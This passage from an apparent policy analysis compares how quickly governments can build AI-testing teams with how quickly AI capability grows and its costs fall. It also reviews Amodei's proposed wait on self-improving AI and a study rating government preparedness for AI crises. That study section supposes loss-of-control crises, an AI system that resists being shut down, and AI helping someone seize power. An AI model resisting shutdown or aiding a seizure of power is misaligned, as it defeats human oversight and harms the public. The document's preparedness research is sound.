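So an ability that costs $25 to use when a government decides to expand its testing would cost about $1 when the first new testers are ready. How fast the cost falls varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It also falls fastest for new abilities, which worry governments most. The drop is 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

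Two other measures track what the best models can do. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Redwood Research found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every three months, even after excluding runs that cost too much compared with human labor. Redwood cautions that AI may do best on the cheaper tasks of any given length. The table applies these rates to the three cases for evaluation.

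| Change while the government prepares | Fast, 7 months | Central, 15 months | Slow, 29 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of a given score | 4.5-fold | 25-fold | about 490-fold |
| Rise in the capabilities index | 8 points | 17.5 points | 34 points |
| Growth in task length | 5-fold | 32-fold | about 810-fold |

The last column extrapolates recent trends over more than two years, so it is useful for little more than the direction of change. The central column is more reliable, and its results are already concerning. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o3 of April 2025 are only about 10 points apart on the index.

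Rapid AI progress hurts a new institute in two ways. The tests its recruits learned on may be too easy for new models by the time the recruits finish training, as happened with METR's software tasks. More developers can also offer an ability as it gets cheaper, so an institute planned around a handful of companies could have many more models to test.

The falling cost of AI also helps testers, who can run far more trials for the same money and hand more of the work to AI, but testers are still needed. In November Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Because the group tests models, its tasks are closer to a government tester's job than most benchmarks are.

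Slowing AI down would give governments more time, but the main proposal offers only weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation for the leading developers that includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it.

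The central case is five to eight times as long as Amodei's proposed wait, so no government could build a testing team during the wait, though it might have time to run a test. METR's examination of Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit into a wait of 90 days but not one of 60 or 14. A wait of this length is therefore useful mainly to a government that already has testers, contracts and access in place when it begins.

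Amodei's plan also depends on such capacity in other ways. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and an agency such as CAISSI would set the ability thresholds above which a developer needs better safety measures, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The essay suggests no values for the thresholds, and the centre that would have to choose them has a $10 million appropriation.

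### What preparation changes

A government can finish some of the steps before a shock. Suppose it already has a reserve fund that officials can spend at once, a list of screened candidates who hold clearances, an agreement to use a secure site and a law that gives auditors access. There is then no wait for money and hiring takes two months, so new testers are ready after 0 + 2 + 6 = 8 months instead of 15. The eight-month figure applies to all three functions, because the site and the law no longer cause delays.

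Training now accounts for six of the eight months. The only way to shorten it is to use people who are already trained, such as former testers, academics and staff of other agencies who join an evaluation every year to keep up. If they need a month to leave their usual jobs and a month to learn what has changed, they would be ready in about 60 days. At a full-year rate of $350,000 each, paying 20 of these reservists for one month a year would cost about $0.6 million. That is cheap, but their employers would have to release them during a crisis, when AI companies and universities would want them too.

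Preparation probably matters more for some crises than for others. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out which by rating government capabilities against hypothetical crises. They built each crisis from a combination of traits, such as whether it was deliberate or accidental and whether it was concentrated or widespread, to keep the kind of crisis they thought most likely from dominating the list. For each crisis, they asked whether a capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated how well the capability would work and how much harm it would do.

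In the pilot, the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that all but one of the 13 needed preparation. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control over AI, at 62 per cent, and for AI that helps someone seize power, at 57 per cent. It was 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The order is believable, since governments already have public health agencies and cyber defence teams but have never had to shut down an AI system that resisted. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the researchers did the rating themselves and covered so few capabilities.

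More importantly, some loss-of-control crises required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government that had prepared 11 might then be hardly better off than one that had prepared none. This is a harsher version of the rule that the scarcest input sets the total. New reporting laws carry the same risk, because they depend on whoever receives a report being able to work out what happened and respond. The EU has required reports of serious AI incidents since August 2026, California has had its own law since January, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

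Mengesha and colleagues would begin with coordination, which costs little and ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried. A government can decide now which institution leads in each type of crisis and check whether its officials know the right people at the developers, the computing companies and allied regulators. The ability to contain a deployed model is much harder to prepare. It ranked lower overall because fewer crises called for it, but it came first when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright.

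Their method shows what a government should have ready but not when to start paying for it. The triggers Loidolt proposes for missile production could be used to set that timing. A government could decide in advance that money from the reserve fund becomes available when a developer reports that a model has crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. In the central case, that would save six months, without anyone having to predict which model will cross the threshold.
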